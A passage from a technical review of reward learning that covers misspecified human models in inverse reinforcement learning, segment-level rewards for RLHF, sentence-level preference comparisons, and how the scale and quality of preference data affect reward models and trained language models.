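Their first, discouraging result is that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there can be a person who behaves almost exactly as the formula assumes but whose demonstrations lead to a badly wrong reward. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the true reward favours low numbers, but the person has a quirk of picking numbers in a tiny range around 0.9. If the range is narrow enough, the quirk barely changes their overall behaviour. But if the only recorded choice is 0.9, the system will infer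 that high numbers are better.

This construction places the quirk exactly where the data happen to be, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition, Hong and colleagues prove a more hopeful bound:

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $\pi^*$ is how the person acts, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the model of the person predicts they act. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour changes more sharply with the reward. Halving the model's error, $D_{\text{KL}}$, halves the upper bound on the squared reward error.

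The limit can still be too loose to use. For a person who is more short-sighted than the formula assumes, the paper bounds $D_{\text{KL}}$ in terms of the two discounts. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, that bound is 800, which is too large to guarantee anything. The proof also assumes that the data single out one reward, but the coloured cubes example shows that this assumption can fail completely.

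In experiments, reward errors grew gradually as the simulated person became more biased. The same held for a model of ten real people playing a lunar landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. Each of these tasks had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the learned reward could not depend on joint speed or colour. The experiments therefore could not show the failures that Tien and colleagues found. Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a general analysis of learning from behaviour. They find that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the reward.

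Baur and colleagues made the simulated teacher's comparisons noisier than the reward model assumed. On the grid with rare rewards, the score from comparisons alone fell from 80 to 20, which probably means that two runs in ten succeeded instead of eight. With all four kinds of feedback, the same change lowered the score only from 100 to 90. When they corrupted the demonstrations instead, the score fell to 50.

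This test changes two things at once, because a noisier teacher makes the assumed rationality constant wrong and also gives more wrong answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, doubling the assumed constant and halving every reward leaves all the predictions the same. A wrong constant therefore mainly changes the scale of the learned reward, which does not affect which policy is best. The extra wrong answers probably caused most of the harm.

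## Language models: how much text a comparison covers and how many comparisons are needed

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. If each token counts as an action, the whole answer is a trajectory, and the designer faces the same choices as in robot control. People usually compare two whole answers to the same prompt. The reward model, itself a language model with a final layer that outputs a number, gives each answer one score. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives this score once, after the last token. A penalty for moving away from the model it started as limits how far the agent can exploit errors in the reward.

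An advantage of comparing whole answers is that both start from the same prompt and run to the end, so it makes no difference whether people judge by partial return or regret, at least if the conversation stops there. The drawback is that credit assignment is difficult, because a single score covers hundreds of choices.

### Cutting answers where the next token is uncertain

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, reward short segments of text without collecting any new labels. To find the segments, they run the starting model over each answer and calculate the entropy of its prediction for every token:

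$$\mathcal H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. A new segment starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold, which is 1.75 in the main experiments. With natural logarithms, 1.75 is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. The start of a phrase is usually harder to predict than the rest of it.

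The reward model gives each segment a reward $r$ that depends on the text before it. An answer's score is the average over its $T$ segments:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $a_t$ is a segment and $s_t$ is everything before it. The researchers fit these averages to ordinary comparisons of whole answers. A single label still can't identify the segment that deserved credit, so the method depends on a large and varied collection of comparisons, in which similar phrases turn up in both winning and losing answers.

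### Token, segment and whole-answer rewards

The main experiment trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with a separate reward model for each way of dividing the text. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, and the AlpacaEval figure is adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10. All the judges were versions of GPT-4.

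| Unit that gets a reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9 | 25.1 | 7.33 | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1 | 31.3 | 7.46 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | 7.51 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 7.65 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 7.58 | 1,940 |

Segments did best on all three benchmarks, but some of the leads are small. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of prompts alone. The paper's tables also don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

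The evidence is stronger for two models that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. On Arena-Hard, Phi3.1-mini scored 19.5 when trained with whole-answer rewards, 23.2 with token rewards and 28.5 with segment rewards. The larger Llama-3-8B scored 18.7, 26.0 and 30.4. Segment rewards also made the Arena-Hard answers longer than whole-answer rewards did, by 12% for Phi3.1-mini and 20% for Llama-3-8B, and the judge may have favored longer answers. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, segment rewards beat whole-answer rewards by 6.8 points for Phi3.1-mini and 3.9 for Llama-3-8B.

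The "sentences" in the first experiment were often only clauses, because the researchers also split the text at commas and colons. Their poor AlpacaEval score therefore doesn't show that rewards for full sentences work badly. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reports that its sentence-level reward model beat a whole-answer reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and beat all competing methods on AlpacaEval. The model learns how much weight to give each sentence in the answer's score instead of taking a plain average.

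Two hybrids in the experiments by Yin and colleagues help explain the gain. The first used the segment reward model but gave the agent only the average of the segment rewards, at the end of the answer. It scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval and 30.9 on Arena-Hard, about the same as an ordinary whole-answer reward. The segment model was evidently no better at judging whole answers, so the gain came from rewarding the agent during the answer.

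The second hybrid used a whole-answer reward model to score segments, and the trained model fell to 14.4 and 11.1, well below its starting point. A reward model trained only on finished answers scores unfinished ones unreliably. PAWS had a similar problem with single-step scores in robot control.

### How the segment rewards reach the agent

How rewards were normalised mattered as much as the size of the unit. The reward model learns from average rewards, but the agent maximises their sum, so the typical reward of a segment affects which answer length earns the most. Typical rewards also vary with a segment's position in the answer. Yin and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward for that position and divide by its standard deviation. When they instead used no normalisation, one mean and standard deviation for all segments, or the statistics of final segments only, AlpacaEval scores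 fell from 31.1 to between 17.3 and 20.3, close to the untrained model's 18.9, and answers became longer.

The agent acts token by token, so the researchers also had to choose how to spread a segment's reward over its tokens.

| How the tokens share a segment's reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 31.1 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| No sharing, zeros elsewhere | 26.0 | 39.1 | 2,666 |
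| Full reward for every token | 26.3 | 23.0 | 1,795 |

The standard setting divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens. A version without this sharing scored 5 points higher on Arena-Hard and gave the longest answers, so the best choice depends on the benchmark and on how much its judge favors length. A third version, which gave every token the segment's full reward, produced short answers because it multiplied the rewards of long segments, including the strongly negative ones that discourage rambling.

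The threshold test covered 1.5, 1.75, 2.0 and 2.25. The lowest value, which cuts the text into the smallest pieces, did much worse than the other three. A threshold of zero would make nearly every token a segment, and a very high one would leave the answer whole. Both extremes did worse in the main experiment, so performance probably falls again somewhere above the useful range, but four values on one model are too few to show where. The paper gives the average segment length in that range as 10 to 22 tokens, "or about 3 to 7 words". Those figures don't match, since English text usually has more than one word for every two tokens.

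### Comparing sentences instead of whole continuations

Every label in those experiments still covered a whole answer. Assmus and colleagues shortened the labelled text when they used SP3O to make GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, less toxic. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of eight prompts. For Online DPO and P3O, two competing methods without a reward model, the researchers paired the two continuations of each prompt, giving eight pairs. For SP3O, they split all 16 continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, even across prompts. The amount of text viewed was similar across the methods.

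The preferences came from Detoxify, an automatic classifier, rather than from people. Detoxify scored each piece of text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The researchers treated the lower-scoring piece as preferred if the scores differed by at least 0.05, and discarded closer pairs. They used the same classifier to measure the final toxicity.

After 2,000 steps and five runs per method, SP3O had consistently lower toxicity than Online DPO for the same amount of drift from the original model, and about the same toxicity as P3O. When the researchers allowed longer continuations, of 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity in fewer steps, while the other two methods took more. The trade-off between toxicity and drift stayed similar for every method, so comparing sentences sped up training but didn't improve the final trade-off.

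SP3O's advantage over the other two methods grew with length, probably largely because longer continuations gave it more comparisons. If a sentence has 20 tokens, 16 continuations of 64 tokens contain about 50 sentences, or 25 pairs. At 256 tokens they contain about 200 sentences, or 100 pairs, while the other methods still have eight pairs. However, each step at 256 tokens also involves four times as much text, so although SP3O needed fewer steps than it did at 64 tokens, the total text viewed may not have fallen.

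Toxicity also suits short pieces of text, because a classifier can detect an insult without its context. A person asked whether a sentence from a medical answer is more helpful than one from a recipe would have little basis for choosing. The classifier doesn't forecast how the text will continue, so the experiment doesn't test the forecasting error in SP3O's bound.

### More labels and better labels

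Robot experiments use hundreds or thousands of comparisons, while reward models for text can use millions. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took comparisons from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They paired replies to the same question and counted the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models of three sizes on up to 15 million pairs and tracked the models' loss on other tests.

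| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting planted flaws | Loss falls steadily | Loss falls steadily | Loss falls steadily |
| Questions with a correct answer | No improvement | Falls on some, rises on others | Falls on all |
| Subjective preferences | Levels off early or rises | Levels off early or rises | Levels off early or rises |

The steady falls follow a power law, so each equal proportional improvement takes several times as much data as the last. For subjective preferences, adding more StackExchange votes soon stopped helping at every model size. One reason is that the reward model relied less on length as training went on, while some of the people and AI judges who labeled the test data prefer longer answers.

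Early in training, the reward model had learned little more than a preference for longer replies. It was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer reply had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on pairs won by the shorter reply then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the others stayed about level. More data of the same kind could correct this shortcut because many pairs contradicted it, whereas none did in the experiment with coloured cubes.

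The quality of comparisons can matter more than their number. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) collected public preference data and checked it over eight rounds, reaching about a million pairs. People verified a small part following strict guidelines, and language models labelled the rest, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark score as the data accumulated.

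| Data used | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Same, with wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Unchecked data raised the score by about 2 points, after which adding more brought no further gain. Training on a further 12 million unchecked pairs did not produce a model better than the starting one. With checked and corrected data, most of the gain came by round 5. In a later training run, about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

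RIME, the filter for robot preferences, also reverses suspect labels. Reversing labels works only if a filter is usually right about which ones are wrong. When the filter used two earlier reward models, people agreed with only 57% and 61% of the reversals, not much better than chance. With the two reward models from the checking process, one trained only on human-verified labels, people agreed with 92%.

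Human labelling alone did little to improve the data. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, checking raised the score by 0.4 points, while subsets of the data in that test differed by up to 0.6 points. Notes on what a good answer needs raised the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and other tools raised it to 3.2. The robot experiments vary the error rate of a simulated teacher, but few vary the information and tools available to a human teacher.

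### Whether better reward models train better language models

All those gains are in benchmark accuracy, which can be a poor guide to how well the trained agent performs. Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with each of four reward models and averaged the results over four benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven reward benchmarks | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
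|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27 billion | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-V2, 4 billion | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The average of seven benchmarks ranks the reward models in the same order as the language models trained with them, but RewardBench alone does not. Training with the weakest reward model made Llama worse, even though that reward model chose correctly on 93% of RewardBench. The reward models differ in size and design as well as in data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better labels.

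Wang and colleagues tested the amount of data more directly, but without reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 256 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the chosen answers scored best on AlpacaEval after 0.6 million training pairs, but their Arena-Hard scores kept improving until 10 million. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' instructions. Arena-Hard's instructions call for concise answers, and the reward model increasingly favored shorter answers as its training data grew. When extra comparisons stop helping therefore depends partly on how the answers are judged.

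They also ran reinforcement learning with two reward models, one of which had started from the StackExchange training. That reward model raised the language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal coding test and from 91.1 to 93.1 on Arena-Hard. Both reward models had further training on the company's own preference data, so the results compare only two training setups and don't show how scores change with the number of comparisons.

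*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does provide a curve for the optimised model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model acts as the teacher, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learn from its answers. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on how far the language model may drift from its starting point, performance grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

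The law fits the results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. It implies that extra comparisons improve performance slowly, and only while $\log M$ is the smaller term. In that range, going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises performance by about 4%, and going from 10,000 to a million raises it by 22%. Once $\log M$ is no longer the smaller term, more comparisons don't help unless the model is also allowed to drift further. The formula leaves out constants, so a designer cannot use it to predict when this will happen.

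### Timing, choice of pairs and strength of preference

Collecting labels during training helps with text as it does with robots. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a Gemma language model together as new labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched standard training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. They expect a million labels to match a billion, but that extrapolates to 50 times the number of labels used in this result. The method also models uncertainty in the reward, chooses informative comparisons and adds a small bonus to every reward, so collecting labels during training accounts for only part of the gain.

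Pairs that are too easy to compare also seem to be less useful for text. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) scored many responses to each prompt and trained language models directly on pairs with different gaps in score. Models trained on pairs of the best and worst responses had the lowest training loss but performed worse than those trained on pairs with intermediate gaps. The reason may again be that the results of easy comparisons are predictable, although the experiment didn't use a learned reward model during training.

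Reward models can also learn from the strength of a preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four annotations per pair and treated agreement between annotators as a sign of a strong preference. Its reward model matched the ordinary method's RewardBench score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the time people took to answer did not help. However, measuring agreement requires several annotators per pair, so the method may not reduce the total number of annotations needed. RewardBench also measures only accuracy.

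These studies did not test whether several findings from robot control also hold for language models. None varied the length of the text people compared while holding either the number of comparisons or the reading time fixed. People might need more context to judge a sentence than to judge a second of a robot walking, and the best length for a toxicity classifier does not show how much context they need. The studies also did not vary the weight of an auxiliary loss, or test whether people judge an unfinished answer by what it already contains or by how it seems likely to continue.
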